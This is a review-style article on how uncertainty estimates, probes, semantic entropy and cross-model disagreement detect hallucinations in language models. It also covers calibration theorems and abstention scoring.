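In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched a model's activations for signs of familiarity with basketball players, films, cities and songs. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable property of the text.

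An entity counted as known if Gemma 2 gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four types of entity, some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, a direction for known names was active on "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown names was active on "Turquoise Submarine". The directions that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The directions for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and those for known names less often.

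Adding the unknown-name direction to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction led the model to invent facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-name direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The directions came from the base model, so chat training apparently used a distinction that pretraining had already produced.

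Part of the mechanism involves attention heads, which move information between tokens. Some heads copy an entity's attributes to the position where the answer will appear. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names.

These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, because they show that the directions affect what the model does. But the added vectors were about twice as large as the activations, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The directions also indicate whether the model recognises a name, rather than whether it can recall a particular fact about the person. A model trained on hundreds of documents about an official, none of which gives a birth year, could recognise the name and still have to guess the year.

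In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions that predict wrong answers when the model does not refuse. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma had an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on sentences such as one reporting that a fire's cause was still under investigation. That sentence describes something the people in the story don't know, so the direction seems to represent the general idea of something being unknown.

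### Feature gaps

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, start from reducible loss itself. They replace p* with the prediction of an ideal model, which has the same weights as the real one but receives the best possible instructions. If h is the real model's hidden state, h* is the ideal model's, and W is the matrix that turns hidden states into scores for each token, then

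KL(p*‖p) ≤ 2 ‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖.

The bound holds because no token's score can differ between the two models by more than ‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖. A token's log probability is its score minus a normalising term, which can differ by up to the same amount, so the bound includes a factor of 2. A small distance between the states guarantees a small reducible loss, but the loss can also be small when the distance is large, since the states may differ in ways that hardly affect the prediction.

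Nobody knows h*, so Bakman and colleagues describe the distance as a sum of gaps along interpretable directions. For questions about a supplied passage, the directions are reliance on the passage, comprehension of it, and honesty. For example, they find the honesty direction by running the model with instructions to "be honest" and to "be a liar" and taking the main direction in which the activations differ. They use 256 labelled answers to choose a layer for each direction and to weight the three.

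The table gives the prediction–rejection ratio for Llama 3.1 8B. The ratio is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers removes no more errors than discarding answers at random, and 1 if the uncertainty ranking is perfect.

| Method | Qasper (research papers) | HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | NarrativeQA (stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary probe, same 256 labels | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
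| Three random directions | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Three chosen features | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Across three models and three datasets, the method ranked first or joint first in seven of nine cases. It also held up better than the ordinary probe when the test questions came from a different dataset.

However, the link between these scores and the bound is weak. To estimate the gaps, the method assumes that the ideal model's activation along each direction is a fixed multiple of the real model's. Each gap is then a multiple of the real activation, and the score is a weighted sum of three activations, with weights fitted to correct and incorrect answers. The score works as an error detector, but the method never compares the model with a better one. The choice of features also assumes that the passage contains the answer. None of the three features would measure whether a birth year is missing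 from both the passage and the weights.

### Ignorance, or topics on which models tend to err?

A probe can predict a model's errors well without detecting whether the model has stored the answer to a particular question. Suppose a model gives the correct birth year for 90% of presidents and 10% of minor officials, and users ask about equal numbers of each. A probe that only distinguishes presidents from officials has an AUC of 0.90 for predicting which answers are correct. Among the officials alone, its AUC is 0.5, so users can't rely on it to identify which of the officials' birth years are correct.

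Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found several shortcuts of this kind in common datasets. Accuracy varies greatly between domains, questions with two options are easy to guess, and some datasets list only one of several correct answers and mark the others wrong. They estimate how much of a detector's score comes from the question alone and subtract it. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on information from the question, and that detectors which do so generalise poorly.

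Another test is to predict one model's errors from a different model's activations. The second model processes the same question, so its activations can represent the topic and its difficulty, but it has no access to the information stored in the first model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with probes that read only the question. On the full datasets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its errors better than another model's activations did. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that one model would answer correctly usually predicted that the other would too.

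Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations were better in all nine factual comparisons, but not in mathematics. The advantage was small. On TriviaQA, with a 32-billion-parameter model added to the comparison, it averaged between 0.015 and 0.034 AUC across layers. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts.

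This is the best evidence that probes detect something specific to the model, but it suggests that most of their accuracy comes from other sources. Even the small advantage may not carry over to ordinary questions, because when the models disagree, any sign that the second model knows the answer is misleading and makes its probe less accurate.

Testing probes on new kinds of text separates the two readings less well. The knowable/unknowable probes transferred from Wikipedia to code, so they did not just memorise topics, but they may still detect the kind of token that comes next. Probes for truth often fail to transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports widespread failures between tasks, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes a well-known truth probe whose accuracy fell to chance when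 the test sentences contained negations.

Correctness labels also mix ignorance with other failures. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two candidates and separately answered questions about the two facts that determined the right choice. One version of Claude answered both factual questions correctly in 76% of cases but still chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those, and these cases made up 61% of its errors. A probe that predicted all its errors would mostly be detecting failures to use knowledge. Probes can also miss ignorance when a model confidently recalls something false. Chi and colleagues (2025), cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that the internal states then look the same as for a correct answer.

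A cleaner test would control what the model learns. One could invent 300 officials and randomly divide them into three groups of 100. One would then train a model on documents that give the first group's birth years, and on equally many documents about the second group that never mention a birth year, but on nothing about the third. The names and topics would be alike on average, so a probe that detected only difficult topics would score all three groups the same. A probe for familiar names would separate the third group from the other two, and only a probe for the missing fact would separate the first group from the second. Ferrando and colleagues' song titles come close to comparing the first group with the third, but new songs may differ from old ones in other ways.

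*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also changes the model while keeping the questions fixed, though for a different purpose. It makes a model uncertain about easy questions, trains a probe on the altered model's activations, and then applies the probe to the original model on hard questions. This provides labels without a larger model, but it works only if the artificial uncertainty looks the same in the activations as uncertainty about a fact the model never learned.

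## How well do uncertainty estimates detect hallucination?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Most research on uncertainty in language models aims to detect hallucinations. Most studies ask a model questions with known answers, mark each reply right or wrong, and compute an uncertainty score for each reply. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a wrong answer has a higher score than a right one. To use the score, a system also needs a threshold above which it flags or withholds an answer (Kang, Bakman et al., 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*).

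This test compares uncertainty estimates with correctness, not with reducible loss. The two standards can differ, but they nearly coincide when every question has one right answer and all documents agree on it, because a high reducible loss then means that the model gives the right answer a low probability.

### Semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. The best-known version comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It has three steps:

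1. Sample several answers to the question from one model. They used ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to 1, and calculate their entropy.

If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace them, and this works about as well.

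Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, giving "1812" four times, "in 1812" three times and "1813" three times. If each wording counts separately, the entropy is 1.09 nats. Grouping the answers by meaning gives a 70/30 split, with a semantic entropy of 0.61 nats. If all ten answers had meant 1812, the semantic entropy would have been zero, however varied their wording.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. They left out the reference passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. The table gives the AUC averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

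| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it the sampled answers | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

Unlike semantic entropy, which needs no labels, the probe was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and it did worse when those labels came from a different dataset.

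The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. A probe could in principle detect any kind of error, but it performed worse than this method, which detects only confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that confabulations were a large share of these models' mistakes.

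Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, averaged across the questions. This score had a higher AUC than asking the model whether each claim was true.

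The method can fail to group answers that should be together. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

More recent results vary widely. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) calculated semantic entropy from five samples per question. On TriviaQA, the AUC was 0.73 for Llama 3 8B and 0.64 for Gemma 3 27B. For Gemma, rewording the question five times and comparing the answers worked better, with an AUC of 0.76. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, resampling answers to the original question gave an AUC of 0.53 for Llama, which is close to chance, and 0.38 for Gemma, which is worse than chance.

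*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* reports a very different result on GSM8K, where agreement among sampled answers had an AUC of 0.89 for an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and 0.82 for GPT-4o. Differences in marking may explain much of the gap. Taparia and colleagues counted an answer as right if enough of its words matched the reference answer in order, so a similarly worded solution with the wrong number could pass. An AUC therefore depends on how researchers mark and group answers as well as on the uncertainty score.

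### Questions with several right answers

Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They hardly need to do so on trivia, because each question has one answer, and the bounds from Tomov and colleagues show that high entropy then guarantees a high reducible loss. Tomov and colleagues also tested cases without this guarantee.

They started from two existing collections of questions with several acceptable answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, and reworded each question to ask for one answer. "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" To estimate p*, they searched 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for passages containing both an answer and the question's main keyword. A language model then checked that each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, this left 31 passages for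 heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so p* is 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They dropped every question that had an answer with no supporting passage, which left 468 questions in MAQA and 2,553 in AmbigQA. The average entropy of p* was 1.11 nats in MAQA and 0.64 in AmbigQA.

For each model, they drew 30 answers per question, grouped them by meaning to estimate p, and calculated KL(p*‖p), the reducible loss. They assigned a probability of 0.01 to correct answers that never appeared among the samples, since zero would have made the divergence infinite. They then tested whether an uncertainty score ranks questions by this divergence. The result can be read like an AUC. It is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the higher divergence, and 0.5 is chance.

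The table gives the range over three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B). The ensemble consists of all three, so it has one value per dataset.

| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.74–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Graded similarity between answers | 0.79–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.60–0.67 |
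| Linear probe | 0.65–0.66 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.69–0.73 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Iterative prompting, an estimator designed for ambiguous questions, tests whether a model changes its answer when the prompt contains a wrong answer. Its scores fell from 0.80–0.90 on TriviaQA to 0.53–0.60 on MAQA.

Semantic entropy and the ensemble perform close to chance on MAQA. Detection is somewhat better on AmbigQA, probably because many of its questions have one dominant answer and so resemble trivia. Within the ambiguous data, detection gets worse as the entropy of p* rises, and on the most ambiguous questions many of the estimates rank reducible loss in reverse. This is expected if the true answers are spread out, since a confident prediction is then a sign that the model has missed some of them.

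The problem was worse in larger models. From the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 27-billion one, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues explain that a small model has often learned none of the right answers and produces guesses, so its entropy is high when its reducible loss is high. A larger model has learned more of the answers, so more of its entropy reflects real variety among them.

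The result for probes is harder to interpret. Tomov and colleagues conclude that hidden states reveal no more about epistemic uncertainty than p does. But their probes had to predict the size of the divergence, and with threefold cross-validation on MAQA, each was trained on only about 312 questions. Ahdritz and colleagues' probes did much better, but on the easier task of predicting whether a larger model would be certain of the next token. A probe may detect that a question has one answer yet be unable to estimate how far p is from p* on a question with three.

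### Is corpus frequency a fair standard?

These results depend on whether counts in Wikipedia are a good estimate of p*, and there is some evidence that they are. Counts from two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, gave similar distributions in most cases, and semantic entropy with Gemma 3 12B on MAQA scored between 0.53 and 0.55 whichever collection was used to estimate p*. Models were also more accurate on questions whose answers occur more often in the text.

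But counting the passages that state a fact does not measure how often people would give that fact as an answer. A passage that lists heat, fuel and oxygen adds one to each count, whereas a person asked for one component might usually name the first on the list. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies with unlimited data. The counts are also small, with 88 passages in total, so the 35% for heat has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

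Errors in p* would push every method's score towards 0.5, so they could explain part of the fall. They cannot easily explain all of it, because the same questions and counts gave a score of 0.69 for the smallest Gemma model, which shows that the estimated p* contains information that an uncertainty score can track.

A more basic problem is that a high reducible loss on these questions does not mean that a model's answers are false. Consider two models asked for a component of the fire triangle:

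| | Heat | Fuel | Oxygen | Carbon (wrong) | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0% | 2.2 nats |
| Model B | 33% | 33% | 1% | 33% | 1.0 nats |

Model A never gives a wrong answer but has twice the reducible loss of model B, which is wrong a third of the time. A is better for avoiding false statements, but B is better for simulating the variety of human answers. The experiments therefore show that common uncertainty scores fail to measure epistemic uncertainty when several answers are right, but not how well those scores would separate true from false answers to the same questions.

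Post-trained models often behave like model A. Tomov and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions had zero entropy on most of the ambiguous questions. This raised their reducible loss well above that of the base models, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they contained less knowledge.

### Confident errors

When Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B for Walter Matthau's first film, it consistently named *The Gangster* instead of *The Kentuckian*. All the samples fall into one group, so their semantic entropy is zero. No method that compares samples from one model can detect this confident error. Farquhar made the same point in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of semantic entropy: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

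Even when a model's answers vary little, errors are common enough to matter. Taparia and colleagues divided TriviaQA questions by how much the answers varied across samples and across rewordings of the question. They found that 83% of answers were wrong when both kinds of variation were high, and 17% were still wrong when both were low.

Models from different developers may make different mistakes, so comparing them could expose some confident errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure the similarity between pairs of answers on a scale up to 1, which stands for the same meaning. They define

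aleatoric part = 1 − average similarity between two answers from the same model,

total = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of other models,

and the epistemic part as the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose one model always answers 1813, and four other models always answer 1812, 1812, 1811 and 1813. The first model's answers always match each other, so the aleatoric part is 0. They match the answers of only one of the other four models, so the total and the epistemic part are both 0.75. Now suppose all five models name a princess in *Frozen*, and each answers Elsa half the time and Anna half the time. Any two answers match half the time, whether or not they come from the same model, so the aleatoric part is 0.5 and the epistemic part is 0.

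The epistemic part can be negative even when a model lacks knowledge that other models have, so it is not always meaningful by itself. Suppose a model answers 1812 in 60% of samples and 1813 in the rest, while the other models always answer 1812. Two of the model's own answers match 52% of the time, and its answers match the other models' 60% of the time. The epistemic part is then 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08, but the total, 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, still indicates uncertainty.

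Using five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five, so both methods used ten samples. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation within a model, estimated epistemic uncertainty was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, an earlier version of this work, also found that disagreement between models reveals errors that sampling from one model misses, especially on questions with one correct answer or close to it.

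Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty had a higher AUC than its aleatoric part on every benchmark. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's score was still only slightly better than chance, which is 0.5.

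Users gain less than you would expect from the AUC. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that remain after a system withholds the 20% of answers with the highest scores.

| Dataset | Variation within one model | Epistemic part only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.2 | 67.2 | 69.2 |
| TriviaQA | 69.0 | 61.8 | 70.2 |
| AmbigQA | 59.5 | 53.2 | 60.2 |
| CoQA | 96.5 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
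| GSM8K | 54.8 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |

Disagreement between models works best for detecting hallucination when the models answer the same questions correctly and make different guesses on the rest. Hamidieh and colleagues found that, across datasets, the AUC of the epistemic part of the uncertainty had a correlation of +0.72 with how much the models' sets of correctly answered questions overlapped, and −0.72 with how much one could gain by always choosing the model that was right. If only one model answers a question correctly, the others' answers contradict it, so the correct answer can look like a hallucination.

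Questions with several right answers are a problem for this method too. After post-training, one model may always answer Elsa and another always Anna, so the method assigns high epistemic uncertainty even though both answers are correct. The ensemble in Tomov and colleagues' experiments also combined models from different developers, and its score fell to 0.51 on MAQA.

Models can also share mistakes. If most documents repeat a misprinted birth year, models trained on those documents will probably agree on it. Ashuach and colleagues found that models tend to be right or wrong on the same factual questions. Shared mistakes may partly explain why the AUC rose less on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues, however, attribute the smaller gain to the variety of valid answers.

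Training several adapters on one model is a poor substitute for using different models. Taparia and colleagues trained five LoRA adapters with different random seeds and compared one answer from each. On TriviaQA, the AUC was 0.50 for both models, which is chance level. This fits the low disagreement that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured between such adapters.

### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

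*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower limit on how often a calibrated model states falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Its theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from other facts. It assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a list, and that the training data contain no errors.

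The limit depends on the *singleton rate*, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The singleton rate matters because it estimates how many facts are missing from the training data altogether, not because the model gets the facts it saw once wrong. It may remember all of those. Alan Turing found that if 20% of the items in a sample occur only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next item drawn will be new to the sample. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, states the result directly in terms of missing facts, with the hallucination rate of a calibrated model roughly equal to the probability of facts missing from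 the training data.

On a missing birthday, the model can only guess or abstain. A guess is right once in 365 times. Abstaining would avoid the error, but if the authors of the training text always state a date, a model that often says "I don't know" does not match them. The theorem therefore includes a calibration error, δ. Let W be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Then δ is the difference between how often the model and the training text give answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/W. With N training examples, it is at least 99% likely that

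error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model nearly reaches this limit. The table gives both results for a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0.

| Training examples | Every calibrated model errs at least | Some calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no guarantee | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

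If the model abstains on every missing birthday, δ is about 20% and the lower limit disappears. Pretraining works against this because it tends to make models calibrated. The rates also assume that users ask about the same mix of people as appears in the training text. Someone who asks mostly about famous people will see fewer errors.

The theorem concerns how many errors occur, not whether anyone can detect them. These errors should be among the easiest to detect, because a base model with no information about a birthday should spread its probability over all 365 days. Ten samples would then all differ 88% of the time, and semantic entropy would be close to its maximum. Kalai and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

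Post-training can hide this sign of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, so it can't detect uncertainty in a model that always gives the same answer. In Tomov and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.91 for the base version of Gemma 3 12B and 0.76 for the instruction-tuned version. The score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen 2.5 14B but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B.

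The theorem also leaves out many of the errors that are hardest to detect. It assumes error-free training data, so it does not cover a misprinted birth year that a model repeats with confidence. It does not cover failures of ability either. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one. V3's varying answers and R1's success suggest that the problem was not a missing fact.

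### Abstaining

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) points out that a model does not have to hallucinate if it can say "I don't know". For example, a simple system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and abstain on everything else.

They argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, makes the same argument.

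To fix this, they propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right is above t. For example, if a model assigns 59% probability to a birth year, the expected score for answering is 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18 points when t is 0.5, so it should answer. When t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points and the expected score is 0.59 − 0.41 × 9 = −3.1, so it should abstain.

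This rule needs the probability that an answer is correct, which can differ greatly from its probability under p. A model asked to name a princess in *Frozen* may say "Elsa" 67% of the time, but it should be nearly certain that Elsa is a correct answer. It should also be confident in "gray" even if it writes "grey" just as often. A system could therefore use a good estimate of correctness to decide when to abstain, without first separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The impossibility result for scores based on p alone would not apply to this estimate, because it also uses the model's judgement of the answer.

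### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get such an estimate is to prompt the model for its confidence. So far this has worked less well than sampling. The table compares the two methods using results from *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*. Natural Questions is a set of real Google searches.

| Model and dataset | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, agreement among samples | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, agreement |
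|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.636 | 0.891 | 0.146 | 0.054 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.613 | 0.745 | 0.282 | 0.140 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 0.663 | 0.824 | 0.077 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 0.641 | 0.693 | 0.455 | 0.140 |

Most of these questions have one right answer, which favours measures based on agreement among samples. A comparison on questions with several right answers would be more informative, because those measures should fail there, while judging correctness might still work.

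One way to detect hallucination is to show a model its own sampled answers and ask it whether the most likely one is true. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method worked better with larger models. On biographies written by GPT-4, it slightly outperformed semantic entropy once the system withheld more than 20% of the claims.

Developers can also train a model to predict whether it will be right. Farquhar and colleagues describe earlier work that fine-tuned a whole model to do this, and their own probe is a version that needs less compute. The probe's results on unfamiliar datasets suggest that such a model may learn only which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated confidence, as in CALIBER, could have the same weakness if the training questions cover too few topics.

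Stated confidence is even less reliable when a model works as an agent. Lin and colleagues recorded four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the current step number. Some overconfidence appeared only late in a task, and averaging over all steps hid it.

Even well-calibrated confidence at each step would not give the probability that the whole task succeeds, because each step builds on earlier output and errors tend to occur together. For ten steps that are each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is about 60% if the errors are independent and 95% if they always occur together.
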